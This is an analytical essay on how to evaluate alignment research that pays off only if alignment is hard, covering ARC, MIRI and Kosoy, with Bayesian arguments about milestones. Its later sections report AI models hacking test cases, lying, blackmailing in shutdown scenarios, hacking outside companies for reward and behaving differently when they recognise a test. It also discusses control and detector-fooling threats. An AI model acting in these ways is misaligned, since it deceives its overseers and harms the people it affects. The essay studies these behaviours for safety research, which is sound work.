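# How to judge progress on alignment research that pays off only if alignment is hard

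## What hard-world research is and why the usual tests say nothing about it

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what the people who build and use them intend. The problem arises because developers train modern systems instead of writing their behaviour line by line. They train a neural network, a mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, on text and then on feedback about its answers, and they keep the adjustments that raise its score. A network that scores well has usually learned something close to what its developers wanted. It may also have learned something that only matches their intent during training, such as telling people what they like to hear or behaving well only while someone is watching. Most alignment researchers try to narrow the gap between what developers intend and what current systems learn by improving the feedback, testing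 models for bad behaviour and building monitors to catch what training misses.

Researchers disagree about whether present alignment methods, improved step by step, will be enough for systems much more capable than people. An easy world is a possible future in which they are enough, and a hard world is one in which they break down before or as AI systems become superhuman.

The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), a yearly census of the field by the research consultancy Arb Research, lists the conditions for an easy world. It lists them under "iterative alignment", its name for the routine work of improving a model by correcting its outputs. Dangerous capabilities must be harder to reach than alignment, and progress must be fairly smooth. No network may develop a goal of its own and plan towards it. It must be hard for a model to deceive people successfully on its first attempt,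 and errors in the training data must not drown out what people prefer. A hard world is one where enough of these conditions are false. In what Arb Research labels the worst case, AI systems commonly seek power, deceive competently without practice, hide messages in ordinary-looking text and interfere with their own training.

*Orthodox Problems* (2025), a list on the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's website that draws on an earlier list by David Dalrymple, includes two reasons for expecting trouble of this sort. First, human values are complex and depend on context, so a small error in specifying them could be catastrophic. Second, a system that pursues almost any goal has a reason to resist shutdown or modification, since either would get in the way of the goal. By the website's count, 24 research agendas bear on the first problem and only 6 on the second.

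An alignment agenda is a sustained research programme with its own theory of how to make advanced AI systems do what people intend. A hard-world agenda is one whose expected benefit falls mostly or entirely in hard worlds, where present methods are not enough. If present methods turn out to be enough, it will have brought little benefit.

### Three examples

Agent foundations is mathematical research on how an ideal agent would reason and make decisions. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, worked on it from 2013 until 2024, when its agent foundations team left and MIRI shifted its focus to policy and communications. In Arb Research's summary of the plan, researchers would first understand agents in a way that does not depend on what the agents are made of. They would then prove what is impossible and what conditions any aligned system must meet, and finally use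 those results to design systems that stay safe when they examine and change themselves. When the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) assessed MIRI in 2016, it asked outside specialists to read MIRI's papers.

The plan needs, among other things, a theory of reasoning under logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that already follow from what one knows. For example, nobody has computed the digit of pi in position 10^100, so a sensible person would say there is a one-in-ten chance that it is a 7. Standard probability theory allows only a probability of 1 or 0 here, because it requires probability 1 for every provable statement and 0 for every refutable one, and the digit follows from the definition of pi. A reasoner who obeyed this rule would have to know every theorem in advance, which no computer program can do.

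The gap matters for alignment because the same kind of question arises when an AI system rewrites itself or builds a successor. Will the new program keep the old one's goals on inputs nobody has tried? The answer follows from the code, but running the program on every input would take far too long. A theory of logical uncertainty would give rules for how confident the system should be without a proof, and so for when it may go ahead with the change. Arb Research lists preserving goals through self-modification as a separate agenda called "tiling agents".

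The learning-theoretic agenda of the researcher Vanessa Kosoy starts from a different branch of mathematics. Learning theorists prove how well a learner must do after a given amount of experience, and a common yardstick is regret:

R(T) = V*(T) − V(T)

Here V*(T) is the reward that the best available strategy would collect over T steps, and V(T) is the reward that the learner collects. If R(T) grows more slowly than T, the learner's average shortfall per step shrinks towards zero. Such a proof is attractive for alignment because it holds for every environment in the class the theorem covers, including those nobody thought to test. *Learning Theory*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, gives a related reason for this work: alignment can fail because learning fails. A model can do well on its training objective and then act unsafely when its inputs change, an adversary writes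 the prompt or human oversight lapses.

The standard theorems tend to assume that the true environment is among the hypotheses the learner can consider. The real world is too big for that, because it contains the learner itself and other agents as clever as it is. Kosoy and her collaborators have developed an approach called infra-Bayesianism. In outline, it replaces the learner's single probability distribution with a set of distributions and judges each strategy by how well it does under the worst of them. They hope to use this to define what it means for one agent to be aligned with another, in terms that fit both humans and machines. They would then translate between the machine's concepts and human ones, and derive requirements for a training process.

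The Alignment Research Center (ARC) works closer to actual neural networks. It looks for mechanistic explanations, which predict a network's behaviour from its weights and structure instead of from running it many times. According to the *Heuristic explanations* entry in the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, ARC currently aims for predictions that are certifiably at least as accurate as estimates from sampling.

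### How many agendas aim at the worst case

Arb Research gave most agendas in its census a "target case", its best guess at how hard a version of the alignment problem the work would help with. It took the idea from the researcher Richard Ngo. The main labels are average, pessimistic and worst-case, with "mixed" for agendas that span more than one. Of the 74 entries, 18 are labelled worst-case, including six of the nine under the heading "Theory".

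| Worst-case theory agenda | What its researchers want | Estimated full-time staff |
|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | Formal accounts of agency, decisions and concepts | No estimate; eight people named |
| Tiling agents | Self-modification that preserves goals | 1–10 |
| Heuristic explanations (ARC's line of work) | Predictions of a network's behaviour from its structure | 1–10 |
| Behaviour alignment theory | Proofs about when powerful agents will, for example, seek power | 1–10 |
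| Natural abstractions | A theory of how concepts form and how to translate them between minds | 1–10 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | A mathematical definition of alignment between agents | 3 |

Excluding agent foundations, the estimates add up to between 7 and 43 people. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people work on iterative alignment. Kosoy's agenda has four listed funders (the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the British research agency ARIA, the AI Security Institute and Coefficient Giving) and fewer than four full-time researchers.

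The worst-case label covers more than hard-world agendas. It also includes AI control (5 to 50 people), whose researchers assume that a model is working against its operators and design procedures for getting useful work out of it anyway. The reverse engineering of neural networks (100 to 200 people) and several kinds of test for deception in existing models also fall under the label. Researchers can practise all of these on present-day systems, which is mostly not true of the theory agendas, the smallest group.

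The labels are rough. Arb Research spent about two hours on each entry and describes itself as non-specialist in nearly all of them. When the previous edition, the *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), called an agenda named "Altair agent foundations" worst-case, the researcher behind it replied that it was "definitely not worst-case, more like pessimistic-case". He or she also said it had two staff, where the census had said 1–10. A commenter on the 2025 edition found that the paper titles in the entry on the company AE Studio did not belong to any real papers. Arb Research says that it mostly captures work that is already clear enough to write a paper about, and it moves active groups with no public output that year to a separate list at the end. Theorists who publish slowly are therefore probably under-represented. Even if the headcounts are off by a factor of two or three,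 there are still only a handful of people per agenda.

### Why the usual signs of progress read zero

Most safety research can be tested. Suppose a team builds a filter to stop a chatbot from giving instructions for making weapons. The team can measure the benchmark gain by running a fixed set of attacks with and without the filter and comparing how many get through. If AI developers adopt the filter even though it uses computing power and irritates some users, that is evidence that it is worth having. After release, the developer can count failures in the deployed model and see whether the number falls.

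Any of these tests can give the team a bad result, which makes them useful. The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) entry covers researchers who organise their work around such feedback. They use light tools for looking inside a network, check them on stand-in tasks and aim for "immediate, measurable impact". In one of the outputs the entry lists, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results for sparse autoencoders, a method for splitting a network's internal activity into meaningful parts. The team gave the method lower priority after it performed disappointingly on practical tasks.

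The same tests can't measure progress on Kosoy's agenda, which is to build a theory of agents. Current benchmarks measure what current models get wrong, and an incomplete theory contains no recipe for training a language model, so the benchmark gain is zero whether the theory is three-quarters finished or a dead end. Adoption doesn't measure progress either, because developers can't use an incomplete theory and don't need a complete one while present methods still work. The failure rate of deployed models depends on the methods developers actually use, which don't include this one. A low failure rate doesn't even show that alignment is easy, because present methods can work well for a while and then fail if alignment is hard.

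Here, a sound agenda is one that would reach its goal in time if alignment is hard. Suppose a funder puts the odds that an agenda is sound at one to four, then sees a year with no benchmark gain. To update, the funder multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing no gain if the agenda is sound divided by the probability if it is not. If both probabilities are 99%, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay at one to four. Ten more such years would not change them either.

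A funder who ranked all safety research by these tests would put the hard-world agendas last every year, even if one of them was a year from succeeding. Some researchers would respond by switching to work that scores better.

### Relevance and progress

A funder who sets the usual tests aside has two questions to answer, and they need different evidence. The first is whether the agenda is relevant, which depends on how likely the hard world is and whether the finished work would help in it. The second is whether the agenda is making progress towards its goal.

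Evidence about how hard alignment is comes mostly from outside the agenda being judged. If evaluators found that the most capable models routinely behaved well in tests and badly elsewhere, alignment would look more likely to be hard, and every hard-world agenda would become more valuable, including the hopeless ones. The finding would give a funder a reason to spend more on such work in general, but it wouldn't help them choose among applicants.

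Researchers who agree about the danger still disagree about whether the finished work would help. The researchers behind the High-Actuation Spaces agenda argue that tools for inspecting today's networks will not carry over if later AI runs on a different kind of hardware. Results from agent foundations should hold whatever the agent is made of, but they are far removed from any system that anyone has built. A theorem about ideal agents may be true without helping an engineer understand a trained network.

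Progress depends on what the researchers have proved, built or ruled out, compared with what they need. A result can be progress and still be bad news. Agent foundations researchers count impossibility results among their goals, so they would consider it an advance to prove that no agent of a certain kind can be both useful and safe, even if the proof ruled out the design they were hoping for.

Defenders and critics of this research both confuse when the work would matter with whether it is making progress. A researcher who says the work only matters if alignment is hard has explained why it has no deployed product to point to, but not what the past three years of funding achieved. A critic who objects that no AI company uses the work is treating a fact that was predictable from the start as a sign of failure.

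### How much "only" there is in it

Few agendas are useful solely in hard worlds. If p is the probability that the world is hard, H the benefit of an agenda there and E its benefit in an easy world, then the share of its expected benefit that depends on the hard world is

pH / (pH + (1 − p)E)

Suppose a piece of pure theory is worth 100 in a hard world and 2 in an easy one, while a control technique is worth 40 and 20. If the probability of a hard world, p, is 25%, the hard world accounts for 94% of the theory's expected value but only 40% of the control technique's. A funder who puts p at 60% would get 75% for the control technique and would have to class it as a hard-world agenda, so the classification depends on the funder's beliefs as well as on the research.

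Even for the theory agendas, proponents claim some benefit if alignment is easy. The 2025 outputs that Arb Research lists for Kosoy's agenda include regret bounds for robust online decision-making, which learning theorists with no interest in alignment could use. ARC's methods, if they worked, would in most cases take less compute than sampling, and developers would want that whether or not alignment is hard. A funder can measure these by-products with the usual tests and can reasonably count them. But they are a small part of the expected benefit, and an agenda can keep producing them while its main work makes no progress.

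## How the value of a hard-world agenda should respond to failure

To value an agenda's main benefit, leaving by-products aside, a funder needs three estimates: how likely it is that alignment is hard, how likely the agenda is to reach its goal in time if so, and how much that would help. The value is the product:

value = P(hard) × P(sound given hard) × B

The product of the first two factors is P(hard and sound), the probability that alignment is hard and the agenda works. B is the benefit in that case, compared with the same world without the agenda. The examples below measure B in percentage points of takeover risk, the probability that AI systems take control away from people.

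### What Christiano's estimates imply

Paul Christiano, who founded ARC and returned as its executive director in 2026, has published rough estimates relevant to ARC's work. He guesses there is a 20–30% chance that, before AI systems become broadly superhuman, existing alignment and control methods will no longer let anyone get competitive work out of an AI system without the system taking over. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before such systems make its researchers' labour obsolete. Counting some smaller benefits, he thinks ARC's work over the next few years would reduce takeover risk by a couple of percent in relative terms, for instance from 20% to 19.6%.

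He gives no figure for B, but one can work it out by making three assumptions that he does not state. Take the middle of his range, 25%, for P(hard). Suppose that ARC is as likely to succeed in a hard world as in any other, so that P(sound given hard) is 10%. Suppose also that the whole reduction of 0.4 percentage points comes from hard worlds. Then

P(hard and sound) = 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.025

B = 0.4 / 0.025 = 16 percentage points

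If P(hard) is 20%, B comes out at 20 points, and if it is 30%, at about 13.

The share of the risk in hard worlds that a 16-point reduction would remove depends on how risky those worlds are. Christiano's 20% is an average over all worlds. He thinks people could lose control in an easy world too, if developers apply workable methods badly, and that in a hard world someone might find another approach in time. If the risk in easy worlds were 10%, the risk in hard worlds would have to be 50% to average 20%, and ARC's success would remove about a third of it. The 16 points also exclude what others would have achieved without ARC, since Christiano credits ARC only with making success more likely.

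The assumption that all the benefit falls in hard worlds is the shakiest of the three, because ARC's methods, if they worked, would also help in easy worlds. Dividing 0.4 points by a 10% chance of success gives an average benefit of 4 points across all worlds. Christiano's figures are consistent with a benefit of 16 points in hard worlds and none in easy ones, but also with 10 points in hard worlds and 2 in easy ones. In the second case, hard worlds would account for only five-eighths of the total.

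People who know ARC's work well disagree most about P(sound given hard). Christiano says the plan depends mainly on two bets. The first is that every surprising thing a computation does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour, which he thinks is less likely than not. If we read these as 0.9 and 0.4, their product is 0.36, so his 10% implies a further factor of about 0.28 for finishing in time and avoiding every other failure.

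A theorist who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 gives the ambitious plan a probability of about zero, though he reports that his colleagues usually said 10–20%. He admits that the stakes affected his answer, because raising it out of fear of overconfidence would have meant talking himself into staying. With P(hard) at 25% and B at 16 points, even a 1% chance of soundness would be worth 0.04 points, or one chance in 2,500 of averting a takeover, which few charities could offer. Stakes this large can justify almost any project if nobody can check the small probability, so the estimate is useful only if it falls when the work goes badly. Defenders of hard-world research have four replies to bad news that can keep it from falling.

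### "No gains were promised yet"

The simplest reply is that nobody should expect visible results at this stage. A commenter on MIRI's 2024 strategy update cited Einstein, Newton and Darwin to argue that conceptual progress often looks to outsiders like "that person is doing some weird thing over there" until the person publishes and everyone else catches up.

This reply is not evidence that the work is going well. For every Darwin, many people worked on strange projects and never produced anything, and an outsider could not have told him apart from them.

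A funder does learn something from the passing of time, though, because even a sound agenda has to reach its goal before AI systems become superhuman, and each year without a result leaves less time to do so. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Nate Soares, then its executive director, wrote that MIRI's leaders had lost hope in their main research programme partly because it was moving too slowly. He argued that the field has a deadline, and that a team that is going slowly enough should give up and try something else.

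Two years later Soares, in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, applied the same test to the theorists whom MIRI still supported, including Vanessa Kosoy. He thought they were working on real confusions about how minds work, but at the rate of the previous decade he expected them to need a century to understand minds well enough to align them. He allowed that early breakthroughs might speed up later ones, or that fifty people might succeed where three to six had not. If five people need a century, fifty could finish in ten years if they could divide the work perfectly, but theorists seldom can.

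Defenders of a failed agenda can also reply that the bet was good but lost. In 2025 a MIRI employee, speaking personally, described one of its research pushes as "absolutely the right bet" although it had produced essentially nothing. That can be true, since a bet with a 10% chance of success fails 90% of the time. But such failures are weak evidence about whether the researchers' claimed odds were right. Ten independent projects with a true 10% chance each would all fail 35% of the time. If the true chance were 2%, they would all fail 82% of the time. Seeing all ten fail would therefore shift a funder's odds towards the lower figure by a factor of only about 2.3, after what might be several decades of work. Final outcomes are too rare to check these estimates well, so a funder needs predictions that could be proved wrong sooner.

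### "Our failure shows how hard the problem is"

When a prediction fails, the researchers can say that this is what we would expect if alignment were hard. Since their work matters only if alignment is hard, the failure seems to make it more important.

The closest published thing to this argument comes from MIRI. In 2017 it began a mostly unpublished research programme to find new foundations for AI that did not depend on gradient descent, the method developers use to adjust the numbers in a neural network. In December 2019 it reported steady progress but some disappointment with concrete results. A year later Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed". He could not say whether the cause was MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the domain or a flaw in the underlying theory. He added that the failure had not made MIRI's leaders any less pessimistic about other people's approaches.

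By its 2024 update, MIRI thought it very unlikely that the alignment field could make progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction, partly because so little progress had been made, "including at MIRI". It moved policy and communications ahead of research. The commenter who had cited Einstein objected to this inference from past failure, because perhaps ten to twenty people had ever tried an original line of attack, and many of them shared the same basic assumptions. Physicists who took absolute rest for granted spent decades looking for the ether, and their failure was stronger evidence against that assumption than evidence that physics was hard.

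A different commenter wrote that if alignment progress turned out to be real, everyone should trust MIRI less on other topics and give more credit to the organisations that had judged it correctly. A MIRI staff member replied that he had drafted almost the same answer. That is a real commitment, but it covers only other people's successes and leaves open what a funder should conclude about an agenda that fails.

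Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives an answer. Let M be a missed milestone, meaning that researchers named a result in advance and did not reach it by the date they gave. Then

P(hard and sound given M) = P(hard and sound) × P(M given hard and sound) / P(M)

If B stays the same, the value changes in proportion to P(hard and sound). The value falls if and only if a miss is less likely in the hard-and-sound case than it is overall. This holds whether P(hard) rises, falls or stays the same.

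Suppose P(hard) is 25% and P(sound given hard) is 10%, as in the figures for ARC. Suppose also that the chance of a miss is 20% if alignment is hard and the agenda is sound, 80% if alignment is hard and the agenda is unsound, and 50% if alignment is easy. These three chances are invented for illustration. The overall chance of a miss is then

P(M) = 0.025 × 0.2 + 0.225 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.56

| | Hard and sound | Hard and unsound | Easy |
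|---|---|---|---|
| Probability beforehand | 2.5% | 22.5% | 75% |
| Chance of a miss | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Probability after a miss | 0.9% | 32.1% | 67.0% |
| Probability after a hit | 4.5% | 10.2% | 85.2% |

After a miss, P(hard) rises from 25% to 33%, so the researchers are right that their failure is evidence that the problem is hard. But the value of their agenda falls by 64% (0.2 / 0.56 = 0.36), from 0.40 points to 0.14 if B is 16 points. After a hit, P(hard) falls to 15% and the value rises by 82%, to 0.73 points.

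The failure does raise the value of a second hard-world agenda by about a third if its soundness is independent of this one's, because P(hard) has gone up and nothing else about the second agenda has changed. If a team argues that its failure shows how hard the problem is, that is therefore a reason to fund independent hard-world agendas instead of its own.

How far this applies to rivals depends on why the work failed, so Soares's uncertainty matters. If MIRI executed a good theory badly, another team could take it up. If the theory was flawed, the failure counts only against agendas that share it. If the domain was too difficult, every hard-world agenda becomes less likely to succeed. In the illustration, a rival that lost about a quarter of its chance of being sound would be worth the same as before.

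A miss can also raise the value of the agenda that missed. For example, a result might be out of reach for almost everyone if alignment is hard, whether or not their ideas are right. With the same starting probabilities, the chance of a miss might then be 90% if alignment is hard and the agenda is sound, 95% if alignment is hard and the agenda is unsound, and 30% if alignment is easy. In that case, a miss raises P(hard) to 51% and nearly doubles the agenda's value.

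An agenda's value before an attempt must equal the average of its values after a hit and after a miss, weighted by how likely each is. So if a miss raises the value, a hit must lower it, in this example by 81%. Anyone who says after a miss that the case for their work has grown stronger should therefore have been willing to say, before the attempt, that success would weaken it. Researchers applying for grants do not usually say this.

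If a failed result is equally likely in every case, no result can raise or lower an agenda's value. The hard-world argument protects an agenda completely from failed results only if the researchers predict nothing, and then their record gives a funder no reason to continue either.

Until 2025, ARC's researchers accepted that some facts a network learns have no explanation inside the network. For example, GPT-2 continues "Barack" with "Obama" because people in its training data did. A theorist who left ARC warned that this exemption could be stretched to cover a claim such as "the model behaves nicely whenever we ask it to". In 2026 Christiano said that ARC no longer allows the exemption for networks that run in a purely computational setting, with no data from the outside world. ARC now expects to explain everything in that setting, so its researchers cannot call whatever they fail to explain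 there a brute fact. Christiano called the new position bolder and more falsifiable, and saw a significant probability that, if ARC is going to fail, this will become clear within 6–12 months.

### "It has been useful anyway"

A third reply is to point to benefits that do not depend on alignment being hard, and sometimes these exist. When MIRI announced the failure of its main programme in a 2020 update, it also described public side work such as Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism and a new mathematical model of agents by Scott Garrabrant. It warned that this work was unrepresentative of its research as a whole. The MIRI employee who in 2025 defended the failed push also said that ideas from the agent foundations team had become foundational to discussions of agency.

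Defenders of a hard-world agenda can avoid a full examination of either kind of value by switching between them. If a critic says that the grand plan will not work, they talk about the by-products. If the critic then says that the by-products are modest for the money, they talk about how much is at stake if alignment is hard.

A former ARC theorist argued that ARC's plan for detecting deception in neural networks would probably fail. An ARC researcher, also speaking personally, answered that the best case for the agenda was a goal between that plan and lucky spin-offs, namely a formal framework for heuristic arguments that works on neural networks. Heuristic arguments are the informal reasoning by which mathematicians become confident of things they cannot prove. The researcher said such a framework would probably be useful for something, just as a complete reverse-engineering of a network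 would be.

The theorist replied that the more modest goal ran into the same obstacle, because any interesting network has learned brute facts from real data. After discussing this with others, the ARC researcher conceded that the theorist was basically right about any realistic alignment application. They found only one application that avoided the problem, and it did not seem compelling to them. The fallback therefore depended on the same unsolved problem as the original goal, so a funder who treated it as independent support would have been double-counting.

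The theorist wrote that if the ambitious plan fails, people should judge ARC's output by the normal standards of interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, and should not think less of ARC than of researchers who never had a plan. He also said that pursuing a plan very unlikely to work, in the hope of good by-products, is a somewhat useful but suboptimal way to make AI safer.

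A funder can apply both of his remarks by writing down two separate estimates before the work starts. The estimate of hard-world value changes with evidence about soundness. The by-product value has to compare well with what the same money would buy from people who aim at those results directly. In the earlier example of pure theory, by-products made up 6% of the total, so the miss in the table would cut the hard-world value by 64% and the total by about 60%. To justify the same grant afterwards, the by-products would have to be many times larger than anyone had estimated.

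### "Their success won't scale"

Finally, when ordinary alignment methods work well on current models, a defender of hard-world research can reply that those methods will fail on superhuman models.

Soares's 2022 essay is the fullest example. He expects what he calls a sharp left turn, a point at which an AI system's abilities start to generalise far beyond its training while its alignment does not. He reviewed about a dozen approaches and argued that most did not address this. One was ARC's plan at the time, Eliciting Latent Knowledge, in which developers train a second system to report what the main one knows. Soares thought the reporting system would fail at the worst moment. He compared it to brain-scanning tools that work well on a series of mammals until one invents language and starts thinking about topology. Soares told people who proposed waiting to see whether alignment got harder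 that, on his model, he did not expect much more advance evidence than they already had.

Critics object most strongly to that last step. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) responds to a book by Soares and MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu have an interest in the answer, because they work at Mechanize, an AI company whose work, they say, critics believe will destroy the world. They argue that a theory that makes predictions only about future superintelligent systems is "functionally unfalsifiable". They think Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee that models with today's language and reasoning abilities would be so easy to make friendly, and afterwards said their theory had always been compatible with this. Meanwhile, developers went from GPT-1 to GPT-5 by releasing models, noticing problems and fixing them.

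Defenders answer that trial and error works only while people can survive the errors. Once an AI system is strong enough to take over the world, the methods have to work the first time, and success with weaker systems does not test whether they will. Barnett and colleagues reply that there will be no sharp line between weak and strong systems. They expect a long middle stage in which AI systems, like Microsoft, are hard to shut down but cannot take over the world, and people can notice problems and correct them.

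A belief about superhuman systems can be true and imply nothing special about present ones, so the charge of unfalsifiability is too strong as it stands. Present behaviour, good or bad, is then no evidence either way. Barnett and colleagues point out, however, that Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of alarming behaviour in current systems, from blackmail in tests to cheating on coding tasks, as support for their theory. If those cases raise P(hard), finding fewer of them in later models must lower it, so counting the alarming cases while dismissing the reassuring ones violates Bayes' rule.

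Even if the claim about scaling is right, it supports only the first factor in the formula, which is the same for every hard-world agenda. Soares, to his credit, applied his estimate of a century to the researchers he favoured.

### How likely the hard world looks in 2026

So a funder has to look outside the agenda to estimate P(hard). In 2023 the AI company Anthropic described three scenarios that still frame much of the discussion. In the optimistic one, the techniques available at the time would largely be enough to make advanced AI safe. In the intermediate one, catastrophe was a real possibility, and avoiding it would take substantial scientific and engineering effort. In the pessimistic one, people could not make very advanced AI safe, and the company's job would be to gather evidence of this and raise the alarm.

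A hard-world agenda pays off only if present methods fail and something else would succeed. The pessimistic scenario is harder than that, because nobody can solve the problem. P(sound given hard) is then zero, and theoretical work on a solution is worth nothing, except perhaps as proof that a solution is impossible.

Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, is among the optimists. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), he recalls being nervous a year earlier. Developers had begun to use much more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Some theories predicted that this would make models pursue their own goals and deceive people. The early signs fit that prediction, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet hacked its test cases and OpenAI's o3 lied a lot.

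Leike's evidence for what happened next comes mainly from automated audits. One AI system puts the model into a difficult scenario, such as an imminent shutdown, and tries to draw out bad behaviour, and another judges the transcript. By this measure Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much better aligned than the models Anthropic had released that May, and Claude Opus 4.5, released in November, was better still. The fixes were simple. After Anthropic added some training examples aimed at blackmail and similar behaviour, the rate of such behaviour in its tests fell to roughly zero and stayed there. This counts against the hard world, because the theory that worried Leike predicted that more reinforcement learning would make alignment worse.

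How much good audits count against a hard world depends on what we should expect from models at this level if alignment is hard. If methods fail only later, good audits now are likely either way. Suppose, again as an illustration, that the chance of seeing such results is 95% in an easy world and 80% in a hard one. Someone who started with P(hard) at 25% would then move to 22%. One critic argues that companies keep adjusting their models until the visible misbehaviour goes away, so the models will come to look aligned whatever is true inside them. That would bring the two chances even closer together. Leike replies that Anthropic used tools for looking inside its models to estimate how much of their good behaviour comes from recognising a test. It removed a dataset that had made Opus 4.5 suspicious of tests, and the model became less suspicious and better behaved. He concludes that the effect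 is real but fairly small, and says he cannot speak for other companies' models.

Leike also concedes most of what worries Christiano. He writes that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because they can read and understand what models produce. When they no longer can, many current methods will not work the same way. He calls this the hard problem and says it is still unsolved. He hopes nobody has to solve it directly. People would only need to build an AI system that is as good as they are at alignment research and trustworthy enough to do it, and that system could work out the rest.

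Others near the middle report the same good news but worry more. Evan Hubinger, who also works at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current language models are pretty well aligned, though he does not think this settles how difficult alignment will be. According to *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), models are becoming more aligned as they become more capable, by several measures, but not fast enough to keep up with the rising stakes. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher quoted in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, thinks the risk from misalignment depends heavily on how hard people try, and that political will and serious investment could bring it down to 7%. A funder cannot use these estimates of danger directly as estimates of P(hard), because part of the danger comes from worlds where the methods would have worked if people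 had used them properly.

Pessimists can now cite recent security incidents as evidence. Christiano mentions a model that tries to hack into the software company Hugging Face to get its reward, and he sees no conceptual gap between that and a smarter model that would try to take over a government. He still puts P(hard) at 20–30%, because he allows for worlds in which better use of existing methods would stop such behaviour. A critic told him that this was too optimistic, writing that developers supervised their models so badly that models hacked several outside companies and nobody noticed for weeks. The critic also thought that such incidents had happened at similar rates in all models, despite very different approaches to alignment, which suggests that the techniques do little. If that comparison held up in careful data, it would be better evidence for a hard world than any single incident.

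Part of the disagreement between Leike and Christiano concerns B. If AI systems doing research would work out a replacement for the failed methods anyway, human theorists who start now add less. If this happened in half of all hard worlds, B in the ARC example would fall from 16 points to 8, and the agenda's value would halve even with P(hard) unchanged. Christiano expects some help of this kind but would not rely on it. He argues that in a crisis people would have months or years, most of their attention would go to immediate threats, and AI systems might still produce research that looks good but isn't.

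## Intermediate milestones for theoretical work

However likely a funder thinks it is that alignment is hard, they need to know whether a research agenda is on course, years before it can clearly succeed or fail. They can judge this by milestones, which are results that researchers promise by a date, but some milestones are far more informative than others.

What counts is a milestone's likelihood ratio, which multiplies the odds:

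odds after a hit = odds before × P(hit given sound) / P(hit given unsound)

odds after a miss = odds before × P(miss given sound) / P(miss given unsound)

Suppose an agenda has a 10% chance of being sound, which is odds of one to nine, and its researchers could offer two milestones. One is to publish a paper, and the other is to beat the baseline, the best existing method, on trained neural networks. The chances of hitting each milestone shown in this table are illustrative.

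| Milestone | Chance of a hit if sound | Chance of a hit if unsound | Estimate after a hit | Estimate after a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes a paper | 90% | 80% | 11.1% | 5.3% |
| Beats the baseline on trained networks | 50% | 5% | 52.6% | 5.5% |

A competent team will publish something whether its idea is right or wrong, so a paper raises the estimate that the agenda is sound by about one percentage point. Beating the baseline multiplies that estimate by five. Missing either milestone roughly halves it, but the funder will see a paper 81% of the time and a win over the baseline less than 10% of the time. Anyone who makes beating the baseline the milestone should expect a miss, and even a sound agenda would miss it half the time.

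The most important number in judging a milestone is the chance that an unsound agenda would reach it anyway. Suppose an agenda has a 10% chance of being sound, and a sound agenda has a 50% chance of reaching the milestone. If an unsound agenda has a 5% chance, reaching the milestone raises the probability that the agenda is sound to 53%. With a 1% chance instead of 5%, that probability rises to 85%, and with a 20% chance, only to 22%. Raising the sound agenda's chance from 50% to 90% has less effect, taking the probability from 53% to 67%. Researchers know best what they could achieve if they were right, but a sceptic is better placed to guess what they could achieve if they were wrong, so a funder should ask a sceptic before the work starts.

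Weak evidence also adds up more slowly than the formula implies. Ten papers, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.125, would raise the estimate from 10% to 26% if they were independent. But they aren't independent, because a team that can publish one paper on a mistaken idea can usually publish ten.

Mathematicians can prove a theorem about neural networks just as easily whether alignment is easy or hard. Such milestones therefore mostly change the probability that the research is sound given that alignment is hard, and have little effect on the probability that alignment is hard.

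### A precise conjecture

Researchers can make a theory testable by stating it precisely enough that someone could refute it. ARC has gone further in doing this than most theory groups, and it explains in its plan why it needs a conjecture.

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) starts from a simple training scheme. Developers build a detector that flags catastrophic outputs, for instance a group of AI models that investigate each output together. They search for the inputs on which the model is most likely to cause a catastrophe, while training the model to avoid catastrophes on those inputs. ARC sees two main obstacles. A model that is smarter than the detector could fool it. And even with a perfect detector, catastrophes may be so rare that none show up in testing, so developers can't measure whether training has made them rarer.

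Suppose the detector returns 1 only when three conditions hold, and each holds on one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, all three hold on one input in 10^18. Someone who could only run the model on random inputs would need about 10^18 runs to estimate that rate. Someone who understood the model and the detector well enough to know about the three conditions could estimate each condition's rate separately, with about three million runs in all, and multiply the rates.

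Multiplying the three probabilities gives an accurate estimate only if the conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the true rate would be one in a million, and the estimate would be too low by a factor of 10^12. In a model with a hidden plan, rare conditions might well occur together, so the main task is to find out how the parts of a network depend on one another. ARC expects these dependencies to be far too complicated for people to follow, so it wants explanations, perhaps as long as the network itself, written in a formal language for an algorithm to read.

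This works only if surprising behaviour has an explanation that one can write down. Mathematicians have an informal version of this belief, that an outrageous mathematical coincidence usually has a reason. Timothy Gowers called it the no-coincidence principle, and the Alignment Research Center tried to make it formal in *A computational no-coincidence principle*.

The conjecture is about reversible circuits, in which every output comes from exactly one input. For a circuit with 3n input bits and 3n output bits, a match is an input ending in n zeros whose output also ends in n zeros. There are 2^(2n) inputs ending in n zeros, and in a circuit that behaves randomly each has a 1 in 2^n chance of being a match, so there should be about 2^n matches. With n = 10 that is about a thousand, and the chance of finding none is less than 1 in 10^400. ARC conjectures that when a circuit does have none,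 there is a reason for it that a fast algorithm can check. More exactly, there is a polynomial-time checking algorithm that accepts every circuit without matches when given the right short piece of advice, but that rejects 99% of random circuits whatever advice it is given. The conjecture lets the algorithm wrongly accept some of the other 1%, because an algorithm that never made mistakes would imply that NP equals coNP, which most complexity theorists think is false.

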